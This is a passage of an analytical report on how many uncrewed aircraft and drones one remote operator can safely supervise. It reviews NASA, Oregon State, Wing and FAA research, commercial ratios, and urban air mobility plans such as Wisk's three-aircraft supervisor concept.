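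Current US rules are written for VFR pilots who can see, so companies would need waivers or new rules. Detect-and-avoid sensors can miss other aircraft near the ground, where clutter hides them, and some aircraft do not broadcast their position. An uncrewed aircraft might be able to fly safely through clouds, but the pilot of a nearby airliner could not see it, and a controller might wonder why an apparent VFR flight was there. The experts suggested a special transponder code to identify these aircraft on controllers' screens.

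The proposal would also make the operator more dependent on automation. A controller who keeps aircraft apart creates radio work but also provides an independent check. Without a controller, an aircraft that lost its command link would have only its onboard sensors to avoid traffic, and one link failure could affect many aircraft.

Near large airports, even VFR pilots usually have to contact a controller. The white paper therefore suggests that control facilities approve lightly used parts of this airspace in advance. This would resemble an FAA system that automatically permits small drones to fly below set heights near airports. An air taxi's operator would request access through software, and controllers could stop issuing permissions when they needed the space.

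This would suit air taxis that pass through the area or use a separate landing site, but not cargo planes that need the main airport's runways. The experts also left open what would happen if an airliner had to cross an approved area while air taxis were inside it. Controllers would have to track these areas and change their status, so a system meant to reduce radio calls might give them other work.

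### Keeping the controller and changing the staffing

Flights that must use a busy airport could switch between individual and shared supervision. A dedicated pilot would handle the departure under IFR, then hand the aircraft to an operator supervising several aircraft for the cruise. Another dedicated pilot would take over for the arrival. This matches the tabletop experts' preference for one pilot per aircraft near airports.

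It also limits the labor savings. Suppose a two-hour cargo flight needs a dedicated pilot for 30 minutes and shares an operator with four other aircraft for the remaining 90. The flight uses 30 + 90/5 = 48 minutes of operator time, an average of 2.5 aircraft per operator. For a 30-minute air taxi flight that needs a dedicated pilot for 15 minutes, the average is 1.7. Neither figure includes handoff time.

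The company would need a pilot who was free at the right moment and already understood the flight. If bad weather sent several aircraft toward an airport together, the company would need several pilots at once. Flights that switched to IFR in midair would also have to ask controllers for new clearances, which could add to the controllers' workload and disrupt their traffic plans.

Another option is to give each operator all of the company's aircraft in one controller's sector. The operator would listen to one frequency, and aircraft would pass to a new operator when they entered the next sector. This would stop different controllers from calling the same person at the same time, though it would not reduce the total number of calls. It would also help the operator understand the surrounding traffic.

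The company would need an operator for every sector its aircraft might enter, including those where it had only one flight. Controllers combine and split sectors as traffic changes, and they may send an aircraft around a storm into a sector where the company has nobody on duty. Hearing one voice answer for several aircraft could also confuse the controller. This arrangement therefore seems most practical for a company with many flights in a small area.

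The aviation industry has also proposed changing the flight rules. SkyGrid's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules* (2026) describes rules under which automation on the aircraft would manage conflicts with other traffic, a job that controllers now share with pilots, who watch for traffic by eye. Wisk says data from its simulation with NASA could inform both these rules and standard radio procedures that would reduce supervisors' and controllers' work in the meantime.

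## Do studies and commercial fleets outside NASA show the same limits?

Outside NASA, one person often supervises far more aircraft than the three that military drone pilots at Ames found comfortable. Delivery companies give a pilot ten or more drones, and pilots at Wing have supervised as many as 96 in a simulation without signs of overload, but those pilots had very little to do for each drone. Pilots outside NASA did have trouble when a change came without an alert or when two aircraft intruded in different places, as pilots in NASA's studies had.

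This evidence is only partly independent of NASA. The Universities Space Research Association funded two Oregon State University experiments, one with Wing and one on wildfires. The report on the Wing experiment includes a disclaimer that it does not represent NASA's official views, which suggests that NASA provided some of the money. NASA also has a research agreement with Zipline.

### Computer models of 100 drones

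US rules for small drones forbid one person from operating several at once without a waiver. To identify the information it would need before relaxing this rule, the FAA funded a project called A26 at ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the agency. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) combines a review of earlier experiments with new computer models.

The project's only evidence about real people comes from the review, which covered about 100 papers. Most of the experiments used two to twenty simulated vehicles and relied heavily on participants' own ratings. Few measured safety directly, such as by counting lost drones or airspace violations. Most participants were not certified drone pilots. For fleets larger than 10 to 15, the researchers found no data good enough to build a model of workload.

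They therefore had to make an assumption. A person supervising highly autonomous drones mostly scans a display, and the time needed to search a display grows more slowly than the number of items on it. In the version that Oregon State later used with Wing, the formula is:

**workload = workload for one drone × (1 + 0.5 × ln(number of drones))**

Modeled workload is 2.2 times as high with ten drones as with one, and 3.3 times as high with 100. The modeling software, which the US Army developed for other purposes, would normally have added the same amount of workload for each drone, making 100 drones 100 times as demanding as one.

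The team ran its delivery model 8,875 times, with up to 100 drones. Fleet size and the number of drones launched together affected workload most, but most of the effects were small. This is partly due to the model's design, because a curve that flattens so quickly cannot produce a large difference in workload between 50 drones and 100.

The models are more useful for comparing emergency procedures. Workload rose only slightly if the supervisor immediately passed a drone with a lost link to a specialist, and rose more if the supervisor dealt with it while still monitoring the rest. An emergency in the airspace reduced workload because the procedure was to ground drones, which left fewer to watch. In NASA's delivery simulations, the same kind of event added work because pilots had to reroute drones around a closure. The models were also built on the assumption that supervisors would finish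 handling an emergency before returning to the other drones, so they could not measure what people miss while switching back and forth.

In a second model, up to 11 drones started controlled fires along a ridge and had to coordinate with the crew. Team size influenced workload the most. Lack of sleep mostly made tasks take longer.

The project did not test these predictions on people. An FAA (2021) briefing listed a simulation with human participants to validate the results, but the team replaced it that September with more modeling, partly because no suitable system was available. ASSURE's work can therefore guide what researchers should test, but it does not provide a measured limit.

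### Up to 96 drones at Wing

Two of the A26 researchers, Julie Adams and Christopher Sanchez, later tested fleets of this size with people. Adams had already found that one person could supervise more than 100 ground and aerial robots, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) argue that the belief in a strict limit on how many drones one pilot can supervise is out of date. They trace it to research in the early 2010s on ground robots with much less autonomy than Wing's drones, which plan their own routes and respond to many problems without help. If the drones rarely need a person, their number should not be what determines how well the pilot copes. This history is slightly oversimplified, since Cummings and colleagues were reporting such limits for simulated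 military drones by 2007, but the argument about autonomy does not depend on it.

The researchers used Wing's pilots, delivery display and simulator. They analyzed data from six pilots, excluding a seventh whose simulator had the wrong settings. Each pilot supervised simulated drones in two one-hour sessions, over an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas–Fort Worth. In the first session, three pilots had about 27 drones flying from ten launch sites, and the other three had about 31 drones from 24 sites. In the second, each pilot had an average of 76 drones flying from 24 sites, with a peak of 96.

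Each session included three unexpected events. First one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two did, and finally the weather became bad enough that the pilot should have stopped deliveries. The pilot could only pause the system, which kept more drones from departing. Wing's pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but they rarely do, and the researchers left that option out.

The researchers estimated workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity. They treated 60 or more as overload and applied the same threshold to the computer model's predictions, which can exceed 100. The pilots' own ratings, converted from a seven-point scale, cannot fall below about 14.

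| | 27 drones, 10 sites | 31 drones, 24 sites | 76 drones, 24 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Workload predicted by computer model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 93% | 93% | 96% |

The computer model, which used the flattening curve from the formula, predicted overload in every condition, but the sensors measured workload at about a third of the predicted level. This gives reason to doubt the A26 results too, because they came from the same software and a similar curve.

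Eye tracking helps explain why extra drones made so little difference. When pilots looked at their displays, they spent 71 percent of the time on a map of crewed aircraft and only 24 percent on Wing's own drones. They were mainly watching for crewed aircraft, whose number did not depend on the size of the fleet. When one crewed aircraft approached, pilots used the displays about 43 percent more than in quiet periods, and their workload rose slightly, by about the same amount with either fleet size. With two crewed aircraft, the larger fleet increased workload very slightly.

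Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones are detrimental to performance. That conclusion is too strong, because every pilot had the larger fleet second. Workload fell by six to ten points between the first and last quiet periods of the first session, as pilots learned what to expect. The model had predicted that workload would rise 18 percent with the larger fleet, or about five points at the level the sensors measured, so practice could have hidden the increase.

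An unplanned difference in the second session allows a fairer comparison. Pilots tested in the first week had about 90 drones in that session and those tested in the second week had about 62, for reasons the team could not find. Workload was similar in both groups, and practice cannot explain that, but the groups were tiny. The experiment also had no condition with one, three or ten drones. It supports the view that going from 30 drones to 76 adds little work, but it does not show how much work the first 30 added.

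### A change in the weather that pilots missed

The high awareness scores are weaker evidence of awareness than they appear. The pilots answered 18 questions per session. One asked which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and in periods with no encounter, naming any aircraft on the map counted as correct. The others asked whether the pilot expected to change the system's status or expected its operation to change, and the right answer was nearly always no. A pilot who missed the bad weather entirely could still score 16 out of 18, or 89 percent.

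Several pilots missed the weather change, at least for a while. In the first session, four of the six had not responded correctly about two minutes after the change, and three still had not after more than five and a half minutes. During that time, the simulator kept sending drones into winds that should have grounded them. Most pilots did better in the second session, when they knew what to look for.

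The researchers could not alter Wing's live weather tools, so they showed the weather as a few lines of text on a slide. A better display might have prevented the delay. But pilots at Ames had also been slow with tasks that had no alert, and the pilots at Wing were slow even though their workload was low.

The researchers planned a second phase that would vary the factors they expected to matter, such as the area's size, geography and drone density. As of December 2026, Oregon State and Wing do not appear to have published that phase.

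### Four aircraft over a wildfire

The same university group found more difficulty with a much smaller fleet. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, published in October 2025, describes a simulation in which certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft that dropped water or retardant on a fire. The aircraft followed planned routes, but the pilots had to command actions such as takeoff, answer radio instructions from the "air boss" who coordinated the operation, and steer clear of other aircraft. The airport had no control tower.

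The pilots successfully supervised all four aircraft, even in complex situations. They performed worse when they had to avoid intruding aircraft, especially when two entered the airspace at the same time from distant locations. Oregon State University does not report how many pilots took part or how much their performance declined, so the result cannot show that four is a safe number.

The pattern is believable because it has appeared elsewhere. Pilots at Ames were also slow to help the second of two threatened aircraft. At Wing, one of the six pilots failed in both sessions to identify an approaching aircraft when there were two in the scenario. Wing's pilots also spent more time looking at their displays when two crewed aircraft were far apart, but they did not have to steer anything, whereas the firefighting pilots had to work out a new path while someone was talking to them on the radio.

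Together, the two Oregon State experiments are better evidence against a universal ratio of aircraft to pilots than either is alone. In these simulations, run by the same researchers, pilots had an easier time with 76 drones than with four aircraft because the four placed many more demands on them.

### Ratios in commercial service

Australia, like the United States, starts from one drone per pilot. CASA (2024), the country's aviation regulator, explains that a company needs its approval for anything more, and CASA's *Flying multiple drones at once* warns that an assessment takes several months. The companies that have obtained permission report very different numbers:

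| Company | Drones per pilot | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Swoop Aero, Australia | 5 | Approval in 2022, with 30 planned |
| Sunflower Labs, US | 6 | FAA waiver for security drones |
| Flytrex, Dallas | Up to 10 | One pilot's busiest moments in 2026 |
| Zipline, US | Up to 10 | FAA waiver with strict conditions |
| Zipline | 24 | Reported practice |
| Wing, Australia | Up to 50 | Government approvals |
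| Zipline | 100 | Approval listed by the company in 2026 |

The Swoop Aero figures come from Australian Aviation, and the Wing figure comes from Warwick's *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion*. DroneDJ reports that a single Zipline operator could monitor four drones in 2016, 20 in 2020, and 24 later. In slides for an international aviation meeting, Zipline (2026) lists a ratio of 1:100 among its "key enabling approvals" but does not name the regulator or the conditions.

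Flytrex has quickly increased the number of drones per person. The company had one person per drone when Mims (2019) interviewed its chief executive, who expected that a person would have to pay attention throughout every flight for at least another decade. Seven years later, a Flytrex pilot in Dallas supervises up to ten drones at once, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a profile in MIT Technology Review. The pilot does not fly the drones but must be prepared to take over. Weather is the most common hazard. Once, the wind picked up seconds after takeoff, and the pilot brought the drone back safely.

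Bringing back individual drones, as a Flytrex pilot may have to do, is harder to scale than pausing departures, which takes a Wing pilot one action whether 30 drones are flying or 90. The Flytrex pilot must identify each drone, understand its situation and command it separately, and a gust front could affect several at once. The simple capacity formula uses a separate service time for each aircraft, so it fits Flytrex's kind of intervention much better than Wing's.

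### What a permitted ratio proves

When a regulator permits a ratio, it has accepted a company's case for particular aircraft, procedures and places, and those details can matter more than the number. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) lets a Zipline pilot fly up to ten drones, but only over areas closed to outsiders and with software boundaries that confine the drones. Each drone must have an independent system for ending its flight safely. The company may not carry other people's property for pay on these flights, and must stop if an outside aircraft enters the area.

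The waiver also requires enough visual observers to watch the airspace for at least two miles around the drones. If that took four observers, five people would be looking after ten drones, so there would be ten drones per pilot but only two per person.

Companies also count drones in different ways. Sunflower Labs has permission for six drones in the air per pilot, but Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver Allowing One Pilot to Fly Up to Six* reports the company as saying that one pilot can support at least 18 installed systems. Both figures can be true because each drone flies for up to eight hours a day, so three installed drones can take turns keeping one in the air around the clock. Advertising the larger number would overstate how many drones a pilot supervises at once by a factor of three.

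A permitted maximum can also be well above the normal workload. Zipline says it makes 3,000 deliveries a day. Even if every flight lasted an hour, an average of only 125 drones would be in the air across the seven countries it serves. Flights bunch together at busy times, but its pilots probably supervise far fewer than 100 drones for most of their shifts.

Long commercial service is valuable evidence because it includes real weather, real faults and ordinary working days. Zipline reports more than 2.3 million flights without an injury or death, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3 injuries per million flights. But the number of drones per pilot rose from four over the years this record covers, so the record does not show how safe the highest number is. The injury count also depends on the whole design, as well as the pilot's performance. For example, it would not include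 a case where a pilot overlooked a failing drone that then landed itself in an empty field.

These figures are compatible with the preference for three aircraft at Ames. The pilots there planned missions, timed orbits, spoke to controllers and steered large aircraft around traffic in controlled airspace. Wing says its individual flights need no human interaction because the system plans the routes, checks its own health and flags problems. A pilot supervising 50 such drones may make fewer decisions in an hour than an Ames pilot with three aircraft made in ten minutes.

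The commercial figures refute a general limit of three or four aircraft per supervisor. They are also consistent with the Langley finding that going from four aircraft to ten would change the task and probably require a new interface, because Wing built its system for supervising a fleet from the start. To match Wing's ratio, an air taxi company would need not only a similar interface but also aircraft that resolve nearly all their own problems, and a safe response to the rest. Pausing departures does not help passengers already in the air, and an air taxi cannot land in just any empty field.

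## How did the research shape plans for urban air mobility?

The experiments changed what planners study about the operator's job, but there is little evidence that they determined how many aircraft planners assign to each operator. In 2021, NASA planners were already using three air taxis per remote operator as an example, without citing a study, and Wisk later proposed the same number. The research had a clearer effect on the government and industry group that NASA convened, which first looked for a ratio of operators to aircraft and then studied what makes a ratio safe.

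### Where one supervisor for several aircraft enters the plans

NASA describes the growth of urban air mobility with a six-level scale. In *Description of the NASA Urban Air Mobility Maturity Level (UML) Scale*, Goodrich and Theodore distinguish the levels by the amount of traffic, the complexity of operations and the reliance on automation. They give no dates because they consider the timing the largest unknown.

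| Level | Aircraft aloft over one city | Automation | People overseeing the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test flights only | Still in certification | Test crews |
| 2 | Fewer than 100 | Helps the pilot fly | Pilots, fully responsible for safety |
| 3 | Fewer than 100 | Also guards against common hazards | Pilots, fully responsible for safety |
| 4 | Hundreds | Performs some safety tasks that nobody has to check | A dedicated pilot for each aircraft, on board or remote |
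| 5 | Thousands | Keeps flights safe without real-time human help | Possibly remote supervisors with several aircraft each |
| 6 | Tens of thousands | Optimizes the whole system | No continuous monitoring |

NASA's documents differ on whether one person may oversee several aircraft at level 4. Goodrich and Theodore require a dedicated pilot for each aircraft until level 5. In *An Initial Concept for Intermediate-State, Passenger-Carrying Urban Air Mobility Operations* (2021), Patterson, Isaacson and colleagues describe a level 4 service in which a "multi-aircraft operator" may oversee "a small number (e.g., three)" of highly automated aircraft. Goodrich helped write both papers, so the difference probably reflects an open question more than a dispute between teams. In their 2024 slides, Chancey and Politowicz associate level 4 with remote supervision and level 5 with fully automated aircraft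 that may still have remote supervisors.

The supervisor's job depends on the level chosen. Goodrich and Theodore write that level 5 supervisors, with their attention divided, "cannot be relied on to detect or mitigate time-critical safety concerns". These supervisors would decide how to use the fleet and would look after passengers, but the aircraft would be safe without them. At level 4, people would still be monitoring the automation while confidence in it grew. Giving a level 4 operator three aircraft would divide that person's attention when monitoring matters most.

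### What the early concepts assumed about the operator

NASA's *Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Vision Concept of Operations (ConOps)*, an overview of the level 4 plan that NASA aimed to release in December 2020, lists the crew's role among the remaining unknowns. The planners had not settled how to divide the work between people and automation, or how flights would stay safe if no crew was needed. Patterson and colleagues then sketched three possible crews: a pilot on board, a remote pilot with one aircraft, and a remote pilot with several aircraft, each carrying a second crew member. They divided the work in the third arrangement as follows, where "first" means primary responsibility:

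| Task | Automation | Remote pilot | Crew member on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the mission should continue | Second | First | Third |
| Monitoring and improving the flight plan | First | Second | Third |
| Detecting immediate hazards | All | None | None |
| Maneuvering around them | First | Third | Second |
| Controlling the aircraft and its systems | All | None | None |
| Looking after passengers | Limited advice | None | All |

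This arrangement would require more people. Three air taxis with their own pilots on board need three people in total, while three that share a remote pilot and each carry a crew member need four. The crew members would also take up seats that could carry paying passengers. A company would save money only if crew members were much cheaper to train and employ than pilots, which would depend on the qualifications the FAA required.

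Later experiments support the decision to leave hazard detection to automation. Pilots at Ames responded to most traffic alerts in time, but some did not know about a second threatened aircraft until another alert sounded. The experiments give less support to another part of the plan, in which Patterson and colleagues expected people at level 4 to monitor the general health of the aircraft and catch developing faults before they became serious. In the wildfire simulation, only two of ten pilots with four drones acted on a failing battery when no assistant pointed it out. A crew member on board might notice a strange noise or smell, but a remote pilot with several aircraft would need an alert.

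The planners also assumed that air traffic controllers would not manage air taxis in normal conditions. Private companies would coordinate the flights through shared digital services, much as UTM does for small drones, inside special areas of airspace with new flight rules. The heavy radio workload that Ames later measured is consistent with the 2021 concept, but it shows how much the concept depends on those rules. Patterson and colleagues warn that such regulatory changes typically take at least five years from the time the industry knows what it wants. Remote crews would also need to be able to talk to controllers when something went wrong. If the digital services failed, an operator with three aircraft might suddenly have to manage three radio conversations.

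Patterson and colleagues thought one operator's aircraft would probably fly closely related trips, such as between the same pair of landing sites. The experts in the Ames cargo tabletop also wanted pilots to work in regions they knew. But one closed landing site could then force all three aircraft to divert together.

### Who joined the m:N Working Group

NASA's m:N Working Group brought together government, industry and universities to identify and remove barriers to multi-aircraft operations. In 2022, NASA listed barriers for five kinds of aircraft, including these:

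| Aircraft | Technical and operational barriers | Regulatory barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Finding out what information operators need; keeping their trust at the right level | Showing that flights do not make shared airspace less safe |
| Large uncrewed aircraft | Several delayed voice channels; slow responses and new kinds of error | The pilot's role; certification with less human involvement |
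| Air taxis | Batteries; handoffs; having operators available for exceptions; the ratio of crew to vehicles | Liability, certification and noise |
| High-altitude platforms | How far ahead operators must plan; justifying the number of vehicles per operator | Certifying highly automated systems |
| Swarms | Behavior that emerges from the group; who does what when a swarm splits | Certifying systems that do not always behave the same way |

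The differences between the rows suggested that no single ratio would suit everyone. A platform that stays in the stratosphere for weeks may give its operator hours to deal with a problem, while an air taxi with a weak battery may leave only minutes. Ames's experiments on handoffs and radio communication directly addressed two of the barriers. A simulator study could not answer other questions, such as who is liable for an accident.

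According to NASA's *m:N Working Group* (2024), by March 2024 the group's meetings brought together subgroups on evaluation methods, exceptions and interventions, and airspace integration. Jay Shively, whose ideas had shaped the Ames assistant, led the group with Andy Thurling of the drone company DroneUp. After Shively retired, Andy Lacher of NASA replaced him as co-leader.

The m:N Working Group's July 2025 meeting at Langley put the people who wrote the air mobility plans in direct contact with those who ran the experiments and designed the aircraft. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) lists 53 attendees, including Langley's experimenters Chancey and Politowicz, Goodrich from the air mobility planning work, three FAA staff, and employees of Boeing, Wisk and SkyGrid. Regulators from Canada and New Zealand and members of the US military also attended.

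### Who answers for a decision that automation makes?

At that meeting, Lacher distinguished authority, responsibility, and accountability, which are easy to confuse. Authority is the power to make decisions or give orders, responsibility is the duty to carry out an assigned task, and accountability is the obligation to answer for what the responsible party did. People can delegate authority and responsibility to automation, but only a person or an organization can be accountable.

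For example, an air taxi's software might detect a motor fault, choose between two landing sites and land at one. The software would have the authority to choose and the responsibility to land. If it chose badly, someone would still have to explain the decision, whether the supervisor, the air taxi company or the manufacturer, even if the supervisor was dealing with another aircraft. Lacher acknowledged that people can disagree about whether a product's maker or user should answer for a problem, and treated accountability as separate from legal liability.

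The distinction affects workload as well as blame. Chancey and Politowicz cite research by Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, who found that a person responsible for a flight has to monitor whatever system has authority over it. Suppose each air taxi makes four safety decisions an hour and a supervisor takes 30 seconds to check each one. Checking would take six minutes an hour with three aircraft and the whole hour with 30. Accountability for a large fleet therefore can't mean that the supervisor has reviewed every decision.

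A panel of regulators at the meeting discussed how to keep the supervisor out of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The panelists thought that a supervisor who must take over when necessary has to monitor the flights and have regular tasks to stay aware of the situation. This would limit the number of aircraft each supervisor could handle. It also conflicts with the level 5 plan, in which nobody relies on the supervisor for urgent help. A company would have to either give its supervisors few enough aircraft that they can intervene or share responsibility with the manufacturer for decisions that the supervisors cannot influence.

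Lacher's white paper proposes flights similar to those under visual flight rules, which would also make the company operating the aircraft, rather than controllers, accountable for keeping aircraft apart. When controllers provide separation, they are accountable for it, although a pilot can be accountable for failing to follow an instruction. Under visual flight rules, the aircraft's operator is accountable.

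### Why the group stopped looking for a ratio

The group's discussions in July 2025 suggest that members found the m:N ratio too ambiguous to be useful. One breakout group noted that the same ratio could apply to very different missions and asked whether "system complexity" would be a better term. The regulators' examples illustrate the problem. In New Zealand, one person could manage up to three drones for agricultural spraying. European operations typically had four drones per operator, and some had ten. One drone show flew 600 aircraft with two pilots, four observers and a project manager, which is 300 aircraft per pilot but about 86 per person.

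Members of the exceptions subgroup proposed expanding the m:N ratio to m:E:N, where E stands for exceptions. Suppose each of three air taxis needs help every ten minutes, while each of 30 delivery drones needs help every five hours. The air taxi supervisor faces 18 exceptions an hour and the drone supervisor only six, despite having ten times as many aircraft. If exceptions arise at random and each takes a minute to resolve, the chance that another arrives during that minute is about 26 percent for the air taxis and 10 percent for the drones.

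The factors the group used in place of the ratio all affect exceptions or the time they take to resolve. Dense traffic produces more conflicts for each aircraft. In a larger area, two problems are more likely to arise far apart, and firefighting pilots in the Oregon State simulation had the most trouble when that happened. Communication occupies the operator and can delay replies to others. The operator's role determines whether an exception takes one click to resolve or several minutes of replanning.

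The finding that communication matters more than the number of drones came from outside NASA. Julie Adams of Oregon State University presented it at the July 2025 meeting, drawing on several kinds of operation. The experiment with Wing could not establish this finding by itself because it did not vary the amount of communication. NASA's radio experiments suggested something similar.

Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems (UAS)* (2026) attributes the change of focus to what the group learned through research. By February 2026, the group had taken its new name, the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group. Members planning the new subgroup on remote crews had already replaced "m:N" with "multi-aircraft" in its title to emphasize people's roles over the ratio of operators to aircraft. Another subgroup kept "m:N" in its name.

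### The March 2026 meeting and the approval roadmap

The renamed group scheduled a meeting at Ames for March 3–5, 2026, to develop white papers in five areas:

- **Interventions and exceptions:** simulating when people might have to step in.
- **Small drones:** finding gaps in the rules, especially for flights beyond the operator's sight.
- **Remote crews:** dividing tasks and handing over aircraft.
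- **Validation and verification:** measuring workload, system performance and safety.
- **System of systems design:** managing many kinds of aircraft in shared airspace.

As of December 2026, NASA and Aptima do not appear to have published a summary of the meeting or any of the new white papers.

The exceptions subgroup's simulations are the most direct attempt to replace a fixed ratio. A computer would generate exceptions at random, estimate how long a person needs to handle each, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often problems accumulate. A company could use the simulations to test a staffing plan before applying for FAA certification. The results would depend on the list of exceptions and the time assigned to each, so experiments with people would still have to supply those numbers. The simulations would also omit any exceptions that nobody had thought of.

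NASA's deadline for the operational approval roadmap was fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, so it had not passed by December 2026. The working group had listed such a roadmap among its activities as early as 2022. The group's white papers on airspace and personnel could supply parts of the roadmap, as could the evaluation methods the group was still revising in mid-2025.

A roadmap would have to address a choice that the validation subgroup raised when it outlined its work. A company could start with one aircraft per operator and add more one at a time, or it could establish an "envelope", the range of crews, aircraft and conditions in which the operation is safe. Delivery companies have mostly gone step by step, which gives them experience in real service. However, a good record with three aircraft does not show what would happen with four in a storm. An envelope would have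 to cover such difficult combinations before service begins, which seems more suitable for carrying passengers but requires much more early testing.

### Wisk and Boeing's supervisor for three air taxis

Wisk's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (September 2022) and Boeing's document of the same title describe the same plan. The aircraft would handle navigation, traffic and other hazards, with provisions for contingencies and emergencies. On the ground, a fleet operations center would have a fleet manager, "multi-vehicle supervisors" and a remote hospitality service for passengers. Each supervisor would oversee three aircraft, according to Chancey and Politowicz.

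Unlike in NASA's 2021 arrangement, no crew would be on board. This would free a seat in every aircraft and make real labor savings possible, although the supervisors would not be the only staff. A fleet of 12 aircraft with four supervisors, two hospitality agents and one fleet manager would average 1.7 aircraft per person.

Removing the crew member also removes some protection. In NASA's arrangement, that person could act independently if the aircraft lost contact with the remote pilot, put out a small fire or help a sick passenger. A hospitality agent could talk to the passenger but not give first aid. Goodrich and Theodore had identified medical emergencies and malicious behavior in an unsupervised cabin as problems to solve before aircraft fly without dedicated pilots. An experiment on how many flight displays a supervisor can follow would not show whether this part of the plan works.

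### Tracing the influence of the research

The best-documented influence is within the working group. Its exceptions subgroup drew on NASA's queueing research to design the simulations. Braun presented the lessons of the hurricane experiment to the small-drone subgroup in June 2025. The FAA's Tim Beglau, who helped write a new rule for drones flying beyond the operator's sight, said at the July meeting that the agency had turned research on emergencies and monitoring into a checklist for that rule. Aptima's summary does not identify the studies, so it is unknown how much NASA's research contributed to the checklist.

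People who ran the experiments were also helping to develop the ideas behind air taxi operations. In 2020, Chancey co-wrote a paper with Shively and others on human-autonomy teaming for urban air mobility. Chancey and Politowicz also wrote a paper that year with David Wing of Langley on simplifying the operation of new aircraft. These papers do not show that a particular experimental result changed a plan.

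Research did not always carry over even within NASA. The Ames tabletop experts mostly wanted a busy pilot to keep the aircraft with a problem and hand over the normal ones. Langley's plan for multi-aircraft flights, as Politowicz described it in July 2025, would have operators hand over the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person could concentrate on it. Langley's approach takes fewer handoffs. An operator with four drones would make one handoff to pass on the faulty drone, but three to keep it and pass on the others.

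The figure of three aircraft per operator has the weakest connection to the experiments. Most military drone pilots in the Ames traffic experiment had called three their comfortable limit, and Patterson and colleagues used three as an example two years after the experiment was published. But they gave no source for the number, and the job they described had little in common with the one in the experiment. Wisk's proposal came after NASA's example, but that alone doesn't show that one led to the other.

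### Did the market set the ratio first?

Commercial plans arguably came first, and the research followed. Patterson and colleagues explain that NASA concentrated on level 4 because market studies suggested that the industry could become substantially profitable at that level. More than 100 organizations took part in workshops on the level 4 plan, and NASA incorporated over 800 of their comments. The aviation magazine Vertical reported that NASA also used information from the industry when it estimated that widely viable, profitable air taxi services were about ten years away.

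The growth NASA imagined would also make it hard to give every aircraft its own operator. At level 5, a single city would have thousands of air taxis aloft. When Goodrich and Theodore wrote, the whole continental United States had about 5,000 aircraft in the air at busy times. With one supervisor for every three aircraft, 3,000 air taxis would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 3,000.

The most direct evidence for this view is that Wisk's plan shaped the design of DRACO, Langley's experiment on interruptions. Chancey and Politowicz chose two and four aircraft because those numbers fell on either side of Wisk's proposed three, and they compared their participants with Wisk's planned supervisors. Wisk's ratio had not changed by 2026, when its simulation with NASA also tested three aircraft.

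Research that follows a company's plan can still be useful, because testing the number of aircraft the company intends to assign each supervisor is a sensible way to find out whether that number is safe, provided that a bad result could change the plan. Commercial pressure does not fully explain Wisk's modest choice of three, which could be justified on grounds of both safety and cost. Moving from one aircraft per supervisor to three cuts the supervisor time per flight hour from 60 minutes to 20, while moving from three to ten would save only another 14 minutes. Three aircraft would therefore capture most of the possible savings while leaving the supervisor more time for each one.

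The origin of SkyGrid's proposal for automated flight rules is similarly uncertain. Patterson and colleagues had called for new flight rules in 2021, and SkyGrid set out its version in February 2026 alongside a separate concept with Boeing and Wisk. A SkyGrid employee attended the July 2025 working group meeting, so the company had access to NASA's thinking. But it also had commercial reasons to want rules that let air taxis fly with less human involvement. Boeing's *Summary ConOps for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* describes Wisk and SkyGrid as Boeing joint ventures, so agreement among the three companies is not independent support for the idea.
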